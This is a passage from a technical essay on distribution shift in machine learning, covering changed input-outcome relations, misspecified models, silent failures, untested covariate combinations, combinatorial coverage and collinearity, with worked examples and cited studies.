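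### How often the relation changes

Evidence from tabular data suggests that p(y|x), the relation between inputs and outcomes, changes often enough that developers can't rely mostly on checks of the inputs. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), the study known as WhyShift, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested more than 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets with naturally occurring shifts and found that changes in p(y|x) were the most common kind. They criticise existing benchmarks for implicitly focusing on covariate shift, since findings about which methods work may not hold when the relation changes.

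A later analysis, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, compared 7,650 pairs of training and deployment data from three datasets on income, mobility and public health coverage. It also found that changed relations between inputs and outcomes were more common in tabular data, while changed inputs dominate in images. Like the survey of out-of-distribution generalization mentioned earlier, it points to missing variables, since tables often lack some of the information needed for a prediction, while a picture usually contains everything needed to classify it.

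This explanation is plausible, but counting shifts doesn't test it. The rules for an answer can also differ between places. In Reddy and colleagues' example, each American state sets its own eligibility rules for food stamps, so two households with identical records may get different answers, however much anyone knows about them. Recording the state would help only if the training data included that state. The contrast with images also has exceptions, such as the crossing with its pressure plate, where the answer depends on something outside the picture.

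### Wrong models that pass their tests

Physicists face the same problem when they train a model on simulations that leave something out. In their review of the subject, Cruz-Martinez and colleagues call a model misspecified if no parameter values let it reproduce the process that generated the data, including its hidden variables and causes. Tests can check only whether the model reproduces the observed data, which is a weaker condition.

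In the omitted-variable example, if x and u are jointly Gaussian, the model "y = 2x plus independent noise with variance 3" reproduces the training distribution of x and y exactly, so it will pass every test on training data, however large the sample. But if somebody raises x by 1 and leaves u unchanged, y rises by 1, while the model predicts a rise of 2.

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues therefore treat detectability and bias as separate questions. A fault may be easy to detect but have little effect on the quantity of interest, as with the slightly different sixes in MNIST. A fault may also bias the result but be hard to detect because other parts of the model compensate for it. Astronomers, for instance, estimate the distances of many galaxies from their colours, using a smaller sample with precise distances for calibration. If bright, nearby galaxies are over-represented in that sample, the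 estimates may be biased without anyone noticing. Whether a fault matters also depends on what the model is used for. The slope of 2 is right for predicting y in more data like the training data, but wrong for predicting the effect of changing x.

Simulated test data with known answers can't reveal a missing covariate if the simulation omits it too. Holding out whole sources of real data, as Fomin did, can reveal one if its relation to the inputs differs between sources. The review recommends holding out energy ranges or separate experiments.

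It also warns against correcting a discrepancy before finding its cause. In 1998, two teams trying to measure how fast the universe's expansion was slowing down found that it was speeding up. Astronomers checked for dust, calibration errors and selection bias before accepting that the existing model lacked something real. Similarly, retraining on the latest pictures from the crossing might restore accuracy whether the cause was dusk or a failing lens, but if the lens was failing, the developers would never learn that it needed replacing.

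### Silent failures

Many models report an interval with each estimate, and a wide interval could warn users about hidden conditions. Gianni (2026), in *Predicting silent failures of learned inference under restricted access*, tested whether it does, using systems that reconstruct cross-sections of objects from X-ray measurements. Gianni simulated the measurements from real scans and removed every ray through a small hidden disc. Each system reported a 95% interval for the average X-ray absorption inside the disc. Nine diagnostics, such as how well the reconstruction fitted the remaining rays, could together raise an alarm without access to the truth. A failure was silent if the interval excluded the true average and no alarm went off.

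Gianni then altered the objects in 240 ways specified in advance, for example by adding small dense spots. A spot inside the hidden disc changes none of the measurements, so it can't change any diagnostic or the reported interval. The main system failed silently in 53% of trials with spots or voids in the disc. The rate was 35% for the faintest dense spots and 87% for the densest, so the largest errors were the most likely to go unnoticed. Gianni had already widened the intervals by a factor of about two so that they would contain the truth for 95% of ordinary objects, but this gave no protection against unusual ones.

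A score computed before the trials could predict which alterations would cause silent failures. Its rank correlation with the actual rates was 0.79 for one system and 0.84 for the other. A simpler score, based mainly on the path and noise of the rays and the size of the alteration's effect, did as well (0.80 and 0.87). Developers may therefore learn most of what they need by listing what their sensors can't reach. At the crossing, for example, they could mark the corner behind the billboard on a map before the system goes live.

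The percentages depend on the alterations Gianni chose, so they don't estimate how often such systems fail in practice. The images were also small, and both systems used the same trained network. An AI assistant wrote the code and drafted the text under Gianni's direction, but Gianni set the main predictions before the trials and published the code and records.

Gianni also tried making the rays through the middle of the object very noisy instead of removing them. With noisy rays, the 95% intervals for the central region, before any widening, contained the truth for 92% to 98% of ordinary objects, compared with about 70% for the hidden disc when no rays reached it. Silent failures still occurred, mostly in the deepest part of the object.

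## Nonlinear effects and untested combinations

Even if developers record every covariate that matters, a model can fail by misrepresenting a covariate's effect. The effect may be nonlinear, so that one more unit of light changes an image more at dusk than at noon. Covariates may also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another, as when rain matters more in the dark.

### A line fitted to a curve

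Let y = x², with no noise, and suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The covariance of x and y is 1/12 and so is the variance of x, so the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. It passes through the averages, x = 1/2 and y = 1/3, which gives

predicted y = x − 1/6.

The line's R² is 0.94, and a random held-out sample would give about the same figure. But at x = 2, the line predicts 1.83, while the true value is 4. On inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, R² is −0.77.

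Suppose the model is used only to predict whether y exceeds 0.622. The line and the curve both reach that value at x = 0.789. Between x = 0 and x = 2, both are below it for smaller x and above it for larger x, so the classifier is right on every input in that range. The fitted effect is still wrong, because the line always rises by 1 per unit of x, while the true slope is 2x, which increases from 0 at x = 0 to 4 at x = 2.

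The perfect score depends on the cut-off. At a higher cut-off of 2, the right answer is "yes" from x = 1.41, but the line doesn't reach 2 until x = 2.17, so the classifier gets every input between 1.41 and 2 wrong. Anybody who uses the line to decide how far to change x can also get the wrong answer.

### Three checks for curvature

The simplest check is to plot the residuals against each covariate. A fitted line leaves residuals that average zero and have no overall slope, so a bend stands out. Here, the residual is 0.17 at x = 0, −0.08 at x = 0.5 and 0.17 at x = 1, so the plot is U-shaped.

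The economist James Ramsey proposed a test in 1969, now called RESET (regression equation specification error test). The analyst fits the line, squares its predictions, adds the squares to the regression, and tests whether they improve the fit by more than chance would. Many analysts add the cubes too. In the example, the square of x − 1/6 contains x², so adding it makes the fit perfect. Noise weakens the test. With 50 examples and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a test at the 5% level would almost always detect the curve. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would detect the curve only about 18% of the time.

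Developers can also fit a flexible model, such as a random forest, and compare its held-out error with that of the straight-line fit. If the flexible model does much better, a straight line is the wrong shape for the data. If it does no better, the relationship may not be curved, or there may be too few examples to learn the curve.

All three checks require observed values of y, and they test the model's shape only where those values lie. Suppose the true relation is x² up to x = 1 and then levels off at 1. The training data are the same as before, so every check on them gives the same result. At x = 2, the line still predicts 1.83, and a random forest predicts about 1 because it can't go beyond the values it learned from. The forest's prediction is right if the curve levels off but far too low if y continues to follow x². Developers can see without labels that the two models disagree at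 x = 2, which is a useful warning, but they need an observed y there to know which prediction is closer.

The developers can easily collect these observations for the forward model at the crossing, because they can measure pavement brightness in every live picture, but they need labels to collect them for the classifier.

### Varying one covariate at a time

Suppose the developers measure the contrast between a person and the pavement in three conditions. It is 50 in dry daylight, 40 on a dry night and 38 in wet daylight. Darkness lowers contrast by 10 and rain lowers it by 12, so a model that adds the effects predicts 50 − 10 − 12 = 28 for a wet night. The classifier's cut-off is 25, so it should still find people. But on the first wet night, headlights reflecting off the pavement reduce the contrast to 15, and the classifier misses everybody.

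The interaction is the difference between the true value and the sum of the separate effects:

interaction = 15 − 40 − 38 + 50 = −13.

The developers had covered darkness and rain separately, so checking one covariate at a time would not have flagged the wet night. A residual plot would not have revealed the problem either, because the additive model fits the first three measurements exactly. The fit would be the same whether contrast on a wet night were 28 or 45. People who use artificial hands have a similar problem when they hold a load with the arm in an unusual position.

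*Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a 2024 paper by Kuhn (of NIST, the US standards institute), Raunak and colleagues, lists accidents that involved several conditions at once. In one, a camera failed to recognise a white truck, presumably because of the background as well as the truck.

Even when the data include examples of every combination, the usual plots can fail to show an interaction. Suppose y = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each averages zero. The best additive linear model predicts zero everywhere. At any value of x₁, positive and negative values of x₂ cancel, so the average residual is zero, and a plot against x₁ shows no trend, only a wider scatter towards the ends. RESET also fails to detect the interaction, because the square of a constant prediction is another constant. The developers would find it by plotting residuals against x₁ separately for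 high and low values of x₂, since one plot would slope up and the other down.

### Combinatorial coverage

Software testers have long had to deal with combinations, because many programs fail only when several settings coincide. They call each setting a factor and a choice of values for t of the factors a t-way combination. For a dataset D,

t-way coverage = (t-way combinations that occur in D) / (all valid t-way combinations).

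Pictures of the crossing can vary in three yes-or-no factors: dark, wet and umbrella. Each of the three pairs of factors has four combinations, so there are 12 two-way combinations. If the developers take four pictures by changing one factor at a time (none, dark only, wet only, umbrella only), they cover every value of each factor but only nine of the 12 combinations. A different set of four (none, dark and wet, dark with an umbrella, wet with an umbrella) covers all 12, but still has no picture of an umbrella on a wet night.

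The savings grow with the number of factors. Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 full combinations but only 405 pairs, and each picture contains 45 of those pairs. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a smaller example where nine of 34 valid test cases cover every valid pair.

Considering only small combinations has some empirical support in ordinary software, where most faults come from interactions between two, three or four components, according to Cody and Freeman (2023) in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*. It's less clear that this holds for learned models. Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing the Degree of Feature Interactions that Determine a Model Prediction* that most predictions depended on interactions among only a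 subset of the features, but a subset can still be large.

The percentage also depends on how the developers define the factors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, makes this point about variants of the image and the text. At the crossing, the developers could treat the scene (dark or light, wet or dry) as one factor with four values and the person (with or without an umbrella, standing or sitting) as another. They would then need pictures of all 16 combinations to reach 100% two-way coverage. If they treated the same details as four yes-or-no factors, they could reach 100% with five pictures.

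Averages can also hide missing combinations. *WM-Cov* (2026), a measure for driving simulations, adds a weighted average of the coverage of single dimensions to the coverage of selected pairs. With equal weight on each part, the pictures that vary one factor at a time would score 87.5%, although they include no wet night. A list of the missing combinations would be more useful than the score. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) searches for combinations with too few examples and reports that adding data for them improved a model's performance on minority groups. It also notes that there may be too many combinations to cover them all.

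### Comparing two datasets, and counting examples

Real use rarely includes every possible combination, so Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed comparing two datasets with each other instead of with the full list. Their measure, set difference combinatorial coverage, can be written as

(t-way combinations that occur in the live data but not in training) / (t-way combinations that occur in the live data).

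Zero means that training contained all the live combinations, so a lower figure is better.

The slides *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) apply the idea to aerial images of planes in California. A model trained on images from the south lost performance in the north, but one trained on images from the north lost none in the south. The northern images contained 98% of the southern combinations, while the southern images contained 88% of the northern ones, so the model that lost performance had the larger coverage gap. Two comparisons between one pair of regions can't establish much, however, and an operator can't tell from a 12% gap how far performance will fall.

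How often a combination occurs may matter more than whether it occurs at all. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* that many faults in ordinary software appear every time the right inputs coincide, so a tester needs to try each combination only once. A machine-learning model, however, learns a relation from repeated examples. A single picture of a wet night among 10,000 training pictures would cover that combination but might have no effect on the classifier. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) had already extended the coverage measures to include how often each combination occurs.

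The 2025 pilot study tested what happens when some combinations are much more common than others, using several standard learning algorithms on one public dataset. As the imbalance grew, performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose. A feature's importance to the model didn't predict how much an imbalance in that feature affected performance, and adding more data didn't always help. These results come from only one dataset, but they give developers a reason to measure how a rare combination affects performance before paying to collect more examples of it.

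### Does low coverage predict errors?

The first coverage measures for deep learning counted activity inside the network, such as the share of neurons that a test set activates. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that these measures divide the possible activity so finely that ordinary inputs occupy very little of it, while adversarial inputs, altered to fool the network, occur throughout. Tests that search for high coverage therefore find many failures, but Li and colleagues attribute these to the search for adversarial inputs. In early experiments with ordinary inputs, they found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of errors the network made on it.

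Later work mostly supports this. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites two studies that found no significant correlation. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) adds that high neuron coverage might only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases.

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) dispute the claim that coverage and errors are uncorrelated. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, its average darkness, and its region on a map of image features from a second network. As the rotation increased, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, and the share of factor-value pairs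 in the training data that were missing from the rotated images rose from 4% to 28%. They concluded that their results "clearly falsify" the claim.

The rebuttal of Li and colleagues goes too far, because they criticised neuron coverage and the rebuttal measures combinations of input properties and labels. The correlation also runs in an odd direction. The share of rotated pairs missing from training, which is the natural measure of a gap, stayed between 5% and 10% and didn't follow accuracy. The correlation disappeared without the map regions. Two of the four factors also require the true digit, which nobody has for unlabelled inputs.

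A second comparison in the same paper is more persuasive. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network correctly classified 49% of the images whose pairs were all covered in training, and 18% of those with at least one pair missing. There was a gap at every angle, so rotation alone doesn't explain it. Part of the gap is probably built into the comparison, though, because a rotated 3 that falls in a region where training had no 3s is likely to look like something else. Full coverage didn't ensure accuracy either. At 90 degrees, training covered all the pairs in 6,848 of the 10,000 images, but the network got only 21% of those right.

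Cody and Freeman followed this up on six small public datasets. They measured the share of training combinations missing from the correctly classified test examples and from the misclassified ones, and found a difference in nearly every case. Transforming the features first to move the classes apart increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons, left it unchanged in five and reduced it in three. These results are hard to interpret because the measure depends on the number of examples. A good classifier makes few errors, and a small set of examples contains fewer combinations than a large one, so more training combinations will be missing from the misclassified set whatever caused the errors. This bias would also explain why the difference grew with accuracy.

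Developers can reasonably use combinatorial coverage to list the combinations they haven't tried. The evidence that a coverage score predicts errors on unlabelled inputs is much weaker.

### Distance and lighting in images of a spacecraft

A spacecraft approaching another has to estimate the other's position and orientation (its pose) from camera images. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained a network to do this on 28,000 simulated images from the SPEED+ benchmark, then tested it on real images of a model spacecraft under two kinds of light. The "lightbox" images have diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth, and the "sunlamp" images have a harsh beam, like direct sunlight. The distance from camera to spacecraft is distributed similarly in all three sets, so a check on distance alone would find no gap in the training data's coverage.

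Dolgov drew a sphere around each estimated position. He chose the radius, about 0.4 metres, so that the sphere contained the true position in 90% of 1,000 further simulated images. He did the same for orientation with a range of angles. The table shows interval coverage, which is how often these regions contained the true value, averaged over three training runs.

| Estimate and images | Under 3.8 m | 3.8–5.3 m | 5.3–6.7 m | 6.7–8.3 m | 8.3 m or more |
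|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, simulated | 92.9% | 95.0% | 92.7% | 89.8% | 80.9% |
| Position, lightbox | 58.2% | 39.1% | 27.8% | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| Position, sunlamp | 58.4% | 23.1% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Orientation, simulated | 86.0% | 93.9% | 95.0% | 91.7% | 81.8% |
| Orientation, lightbox | 22.8% | 29.0% | 27.5% | 24.5% | 19.7% |
| Orientation, sunlamp | 11.1% | 11.6% | 11.3% | 10.3% | 7.1% |

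Distance and lighting interact in their effect on coverage for position. The two real lighting conditions, lightbox and sunlamp, give almost the same coverage at the shortest distances but differ by 25 points at the longest. From the nearest group to the farthest, coverage falls by 12 points on simulated images, 33 under the lightbox and 58 under the sunlamp. For orientation, the corresponding falls are 4, 3 and 4 points. Harsh light makes the orientation estimates much worse, but by about the same amount at every distance.

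An apparent interaction can come from the choice of scale, so it helps to check others. Between the nearest group and the farthest, the odds that the sphere contains the true position (the chance that it does divided by the chance that it doesn't) fall by a factor of about 3 on simulated images and 4 under the lightbox. On that scale, the lightbox barely interacts with distance. Under the sunlamp, the odds fall by a factor of roughly 1,000. Dolgov also let the sphere grow in proportion to distance. Coverage then rose with distance on simulated images, from 73.9% to 96.4%, and changed little under the lightbox, but it still fell under the sunlamp, from 35.0% to 0.2%.

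Errors in the network's distance estimates explain much of the collapse. On simulated images, the estimate rises by about a metre for each extra metre of true distance. Under the sunlamp, it rises by only 0.11 to 0.33 metres, so the network greatly underestimates the distance to faraway spacecraft. Harsh light also has a nonlinear effect on the camera, because a pixel at its maximum value can't get any brighter. About 2.8% of the pixels in the sunlamp images are at or near that maximum, compared with less than 0.1% in the simulated and lightbox images.

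Dolgov tried to fill the gap by adding random changes of brightness and contrast, blur, noise and soft patches of glare to the simulated images. This improved position coverage in the farthest group from 24.9% to 33.9% under the lightbox, but under the sunlamp it stayed close to zero. The added glare was smooth, while a real beam makes sharp highlights and hard shadows. Developers therefore can't count glare as covered just because the training images contain one kind of glare.

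The simulated training images included nothing like the sunlamp at any distance, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of a missing combination of two familiar conditions. Dolgov had written down predictions for many of the other experiments, but he noticed the collapse with distance only after seeing the results. The same collapse occurred in all four versions of the network, with coverage of at most 1.4% in the farthest sunlamp group, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The network was deliberately simple, and a better estimator might fail less or differently.

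## Collinearity: covariates that moved together in training

If the developers of the crossing camera add dusk pictures to their training data, the street lamps will be on in all of them and off in every daytime picture. Suppose each new picture is 44 brighter than the forward model predicts, like the earlier one with a brightness of 130 instead of 86. If the developers add two terms to the model, one for low light and one for the lamps, the pictures determine only a sum:

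low-light effect + lamp effect = 44.

Effects of 0 and 44 fit perfectly, but so do 44 and 0, or 100 and −56. Held-out dusk pictures don't show which pair is right, because the lamps are on in those too. Many fitting programs choose the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is 22 and 22, but that rule provides no evidence about the lamps.

Then a power cut puts the lamps out one evening. The three pairs predict a brightness of 86, 130 and 186, and the even split predicts 108. The developers had recorded both covariates, so the problem isn't a missing covariate. The training data include both low light and unlit lamps, but never together.

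### Variance inflation

Collinearity is usually imperfect. Suppose the lamps brighten gradually as daylight fades. Let x₁ be darkness and x₂ lamp power, both standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation in training is 0.95. The developers fit a linear model with an intercept and effects b₁ and b₂.

The variance inflation factor measures how much collinearity increases the uncertainty about one covariate's effect:

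variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²),

where R² comes from predicting that covariate from all the others. With two covariates, R² is the squared correlation, 0.9025, so the factor is 10.3. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, the standard error of each effect is 0.32, compared with 0.10 if the covariates were uncorrelated. The 100 examples are worth only about ten uncorrelated ones for estimating either effect.

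They are still good for estimating the sum b₁ + b₂, which has a standard error of 0.10, but the standard error of the difference b₁ − b₂ is 0.63.

*Collinearity*, a review for ecologists (Dormann, Elith and colleagues, 2013), lists common rules of thumb for when collinearity is too high, including a variance inflation factor above 10 and a correlation above 0.7 between any two covariates. With only two covariates, the second rule is much stricter, since a correlation of 0.7 gives a variance inflation factor of about 2. With more covariates, collinearity can be severe even when every pairwise correlation is below 0.7. For example, the percentages of sand, silt and clay in soil add up to 100, so any two determine the third exactly and the variance inflation factor is infinite. Yet if all three have equal variance, the correlation between each pair is only −0.5, which is within the second rule's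 limit.

### Mahalanobis distance

The variance inflation factor describes the training data as a whole. To judge a single input, the developers can use the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the list of training averages and Σ is the training covariance matrix. For two standardised covariates with correlation r, this becomes

d² = (x₁² − 2r x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − r²).

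The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) both lie well within each covariate's range, and both are 2.1 from the centre in a straight line. At r = 0.95, the squared Mahalanobis distance d² is 0.225/0.0975 = 2.3 for the first point and 8.775/0.0975 = 90 for the second.

The second distance is large because x₁ − x₂ barely varies in training, where its standard deviation is 0.32. At (1.5, −1.5) the difference is 3, which is 9.5 standard deviations from the average, so d² is 9.5², or about 90. If the training data are Gaussian, about a third of the examples have a larger d² than the first point, and practically none have a larger d² than the second.

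The distance also determines how uncertain a linear model's prediction is. For a model fitted by least squares to n examples with noise variance σ²,

variance of the prediction at x = (σ²/n) × (1 + d²).

With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, the prediction has a standard error of 0.18 at (1.5, 1.5) and 0.95 at (1.5, −1.5). The formula assumes that the true relation is linear. It includes the uncertainty from estimating the effects but not the noise in the new observation.

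### Interpretation and prediction

Many practitioners believe that collinearity makes a model harder to interpret but doesn't harm its predictions. Lee and Chien (2019), in *Pitfalls and Protocols in Practice of Manufacturing Data Science*, advise analysts to focus on the model's error rather than its coefficients if they only want predictions. They add that collinearity doesn't significantly harm the performance of random forests, neural networks and similar methods.

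The formula supports them for data like the training data. Averaged over the training examples, d² equals the number of covariates, whatever their correlation. With two covariates, the average variance of the predictions is therefore 0.03 here, whether the correlation is 0.95 or zero. Collinearity thus barely affects a held-out score.

But this argument holds only if the correlation persists in deployment. If darkness and lamp power keep the same averages and spreads in use but no longer correlate, the average d² rises to 2 × 10.3 = 20.5, and the average variance is about seven times as large. At (1.5, −1.5), the model predicts the intercept plus 1.5 × (b₁ − b₂). The accuracy of this prediction depends on how the model divides the total effect between the two covariates, so, contrary to the objection, the division matters for prediction as well as interpretation.

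Someone might reply that more data would fix this. With 10,000 examples at the same correlation, the standard error at (1.5, −1.5) falls from 0.95 to 0.095. That is true if the model is right in every other respect, but collinearity magnifies small faults that no amount of data removes. Suppose y equals x₁ exactly and x₂ has no effect, but the developers record x₁ with noise of variance 0.1. With unlimited data, least squares gives

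predicted y = 0.49 × recorded x₁ + 0.48 × x₂.

The model assigns half the effect to x₂, which has no effect of its own, because x₂ helps correct for the noise in x₁. The table shows how including x₂ changes R².

| Model | R² on held-out data (correlation 0.95) | R² in deployment (correlation 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded x₁ only | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Recorded x₁ and x₂ | 0.95 | 0.49 |

As with the omitted variable, the wrong model gets the better held-out score. Predicted covariates always contain some error of this kind, so developers should expect the same transfer of effects when they estimate one covariate with an inverse model and record a collinear one directly.

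### Objects and their backgrounds

In shortcut learning, a model relies on something that accompanied the right answer in training but doesn't determine it. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell cows from camels using 500 photographs of each. The cows stand on grass in 475 photographs, and the camels stand on sand in 475. A classifier that uses only the ground gets 95% right, on held-out photographs too. If each animal is equally likely to stand on either surface in deployment, the classifier gets 50% right.

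The animal and the ground are collinear. Only 50 of the 1,000 photographs show an animal off its usual ground. The correlation is 0.9, which gives a variance inflation factor of 5.3, so a check using the common threshold of 10 would miss the problem.

Photographs differ from the lamp example in two ways. The developers already know that the animal should determine the answer, but they can't delete the ground from the inputs as they could delete a column from a table. They also can't calculate a variance inflation factor until someone records the type of ground or an inverse model predicts it. A network may rely on the ground for a similar reason to the one that led the regression to assign half the effect to x₂. A large patch of green is easier to recognise than a distant, half-hidden animal, so using the ground can improve the training score even when the network has partly learned to recognise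 animals.

### Changed correlations in ecology

Ecologists often fit a model in one region or period and apply it to another, so they worry about correlations between covariates changing. Dormann and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts plant growth from temperature and rainfall. If rainfall is what actually limits growth but the two covariates are correlated, the model may attribute some of rainfall's effect to temperature. It would then wrongly predict a change in growth if the climate warms but rainfall stays the same.

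Correlations between covariates can change over time. In records from four American cities, the correlation between daily temperature and rainfall varied by as much as 0.2 over the decades and sometimes changed sign. The correlation between temperature and the dryness of the air was steadier, at about 0.8 with fluctuations of 0.1, which Dormann and colleagues attribute to a direct physical link. Developers who find two collinear covariates should therefore ask what makes them move together and whether that will still hold in deployment.

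Dormann and colleagues measured the harm by simulating 4,000 datasets, each with 21 covariates, 20 of which formed four correlated groups of five. They varied the strength of the correlations and used five true relations between the covariates and the response, from a single straight line to curves with an interaction. They then fitted models by 23 methods and tested them on data in which the correlations were the same, slightly stronger or weaker, disappeared only at high values, or were absent.

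When correlations stayed the same or changed slightly, the average error didn't grow as collinearity increased. When the correlations broke down at high values or vanished, errors grew substantially and became much more variable. Methods designed for collinearity did no better overall than dropping one covariate from each highly correlated pair, and tree-based methods handled collinearity no better than regression. This counts against Lee and Chien's reassurance about random forests, at least where correlations change. The results may overstate how well dropping covariates works, because in four of the five relations no more than one covariate in each group affected the outcome.

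The only model that predicted almost perfectly on every test set was the one that Dormann and colleagues had given the correct form of the relation, leaving just the coefficients to estimate. Collinearity is therefore most dangerous when the analyst is also unsure which covariates matter or what shape their effects have, which is nearly always the case in machine learning.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, addressed the dispute about prediction by testing Maxent, a popular program that predicts where a species can live from the places where people have found it. They modelled 22 North American carnivores and nine Australian marsupials, holding out records at random for some tests and a whole block of territory for others. Leaving out highly correlated covariates made no significant difference to performance. But models did worse in a new area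 when the correlations there differed from those in training, or when its climate was further from the training climate.

Both sides of the dispute can claim support from this, because collinearity in training did little harm by itself but a change in collinearity was harmful. Feng and colleagues measure the change as the average absolute difference between the entries of the two correlation matrices, which developers can calculate without labels.

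A poor forecast alone doesn't show that collinearity has changed. In *Days of Future Passed*, Estrada-Peña (2026) fitted models of four tick species to the records of one decade and tested them on later decades. Models that fitted their own decade well often forecast later ones badly. Estrada-Peña suggests that uneven warming could break the link between winter and annual temperatures, but didn't measure whether it had. He attributes the poor forecasts mainly to training records that covered too little of the climate in which the ticks live.

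### New values and new combinations

Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, built a tool called ExDet (short for extrapolation detection) that separates two kinds of unfamiliar input. If any covariate is outside its training range, the input gets a negative score, which adds up how far outside each covariate lies. If every covariate is within its range, the score is

d² of the input / largest d² of any training example.

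A score above 1 indicates a new combination of familiar values. With 1,000 Gaussian training examples, the largest d² is typically about 14, so (1.5, 1.5) would score about 0.2 and (1.5, −1.5) about 6.5.

Mesgaran and colleagues applied the tool to a model of *Acacia cyclops*, an Australian shrub that people have introduced to other countries. Worldwide, 10,785 points had climates within the training range of every covariate, but 6,617 of them (61%) had new combinations of covariate values. This percentage does not measure how often the model was wrong at those points.

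ExDet also identifies the most influential covariate for each unfamiliar input. For a new combination of values, this is the covariate whose removal reduces the Mahalanobis distance most, according to the manual for *r.exdet*, a version of ExDet for the GRASS mapping software. At (1.5, −1.5), the two covariates tie, because removing either one reduces d² from 90 to 2.25. Even without a tie, a developer shouldn't treat the identified covariate as the cause, because the problem is the combination of values.

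ExDet's results depend on which covariates are included. The guide to dsmextra, an R package that runs ExDet, gives an example using sperm whale surveys off the American east coast. With five covariates, the tool flagged 110 of 5,285 map cells, 45 of them as new combinations. With only depth, sea temperature and biological productivity, it flagged 252, 213 of them as new combinations. Adding covariates can lower the count because the tool divides each cell's distance by the largest distance in the training data, which also increases.

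That choice of divisor makes the tool sensitive to outliers. If the training data include one evening with a power cut, its d² may be so large that all later power cuts score below 1, although the model can learn very little from one example. Mahalanobis distance also treats the training data as one oval cloud, so an input in an empty region near the middle gets a low score. The dsmextra guide therefore recommends also counting nearby training examples.

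### Two results about covariance

Synthetic data from a generative model may not fill gaps in the training data. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (Riasat, 2026) proves that synthetic data can match the distribution of every variable exactly and still have the wrong covariances. For instance, a generator could reproduce the spread of darkness and of lamp power but give them a correlation of −0.95.

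Riasat measures the error by subtracting one covariance matrix from the other, squaring the entries, adding them up and taking the square root. In this example, two entries differ by 1.9 each, so the result is √(2 × 1.9²) = 2.69. The measure depends on the variables' units, so Riasat also reports a version based on correlations. Neither version captures dependence beyond covariance, such as a tendency for two variables to reach extremes together.

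A second theorem in the paper concerns the slope from regressing an answer on one covariate. If the covariance between them changes sign while both variances stay the same, the slope changes sign. This is a change in the relation between the covariate and the answer, and it can happen without collinearity.

In *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection*, Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025) ask which differences between synthetic and real data increase a linear model's error. They assume that the target depends on the features in the same way in both datasets, and that the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. In the simpler of their two settings, they also assume that there are more real examples than features.

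If a model trains on real and synthetic data together, its error on real data provably depends on the covariances of the two datasets but not on their averages. A difference in covariance can affect every direction, while a difference in averages affects only one or two among thousands, and the real examples are enough to estimate the effects along those. In experiments with image classifiers, choosing synthetic images to match the covariance of the real ones worked as well as several recent selection methods, and often better.

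It would be easy to conclude that developers can ignore a change in averages, but the theorem doesn't cover the usual case of a deployed model, which has trained on no deployment data at all. For that case, Rezaei and colleagues prove that both kinds of change matter. With more examples than features, and with the averages at zero, the error is proportional to

trace(Σ_deployment × Σ_training⁻¹),

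where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the deployment inputs. For darkness and lamp power, it is the figure calculated above, which rises from 2 to 20.5 when the correlation disappears.

### Collecting examples that separate the covariates

A few examples that break the correlation can improve a prediction as much as hundreds that follow it. Suppose the developers add six examples to their 100, three at (1.5, −1.5) and three at (−1.5, 1.5). The standard error of the prediction at (1.5, −1.5) falls from 0.95 to 0.39. They would need about 500 more examples with the old correlation to get the same improvement.

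At the crossing, that means asking the city to switch the lamps off on a few evenings and on during a few afternoons. Dormann and colleagues likewise say the best way to deal with collinearity caused by poor sampling is to avoid it by sampling a representative range of conditions. This doesn't work for covariates that are too closely tied, such as an insect's length and weight, which both reflect its size. A sampler will find few long, light insects, but the model will also rarely be used on them.

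## A worked case: controlling artificial hands with muscle signals

The crossing example is invented, so nobody can test a diagnosis on it. Artificial hands controlled by muscle signals are a real case. Their controllers often score well in the laboratory but work less well than expected at home. Researchers can measure or set most of the covariates that might explain the difference, such as arm and wrist position, the weight the arm carries, movement speed and sensor placement.

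Estimates of how many users give up on these hands vary. *Compact Deep Learning Models and Auxiliary Methods for Robust Myoelectric Control* (Teh, 2022) cites rejection rates of 39% in 2007 and 44% in 2020, and *The Influence of Training With Visual Biofeedback on the Predictability* (Nawfel, Englehart and Scheme, 2022) cites 23%. Both list unreliable or unpredictable control among the reasons.

### From muscle signal to hand movement

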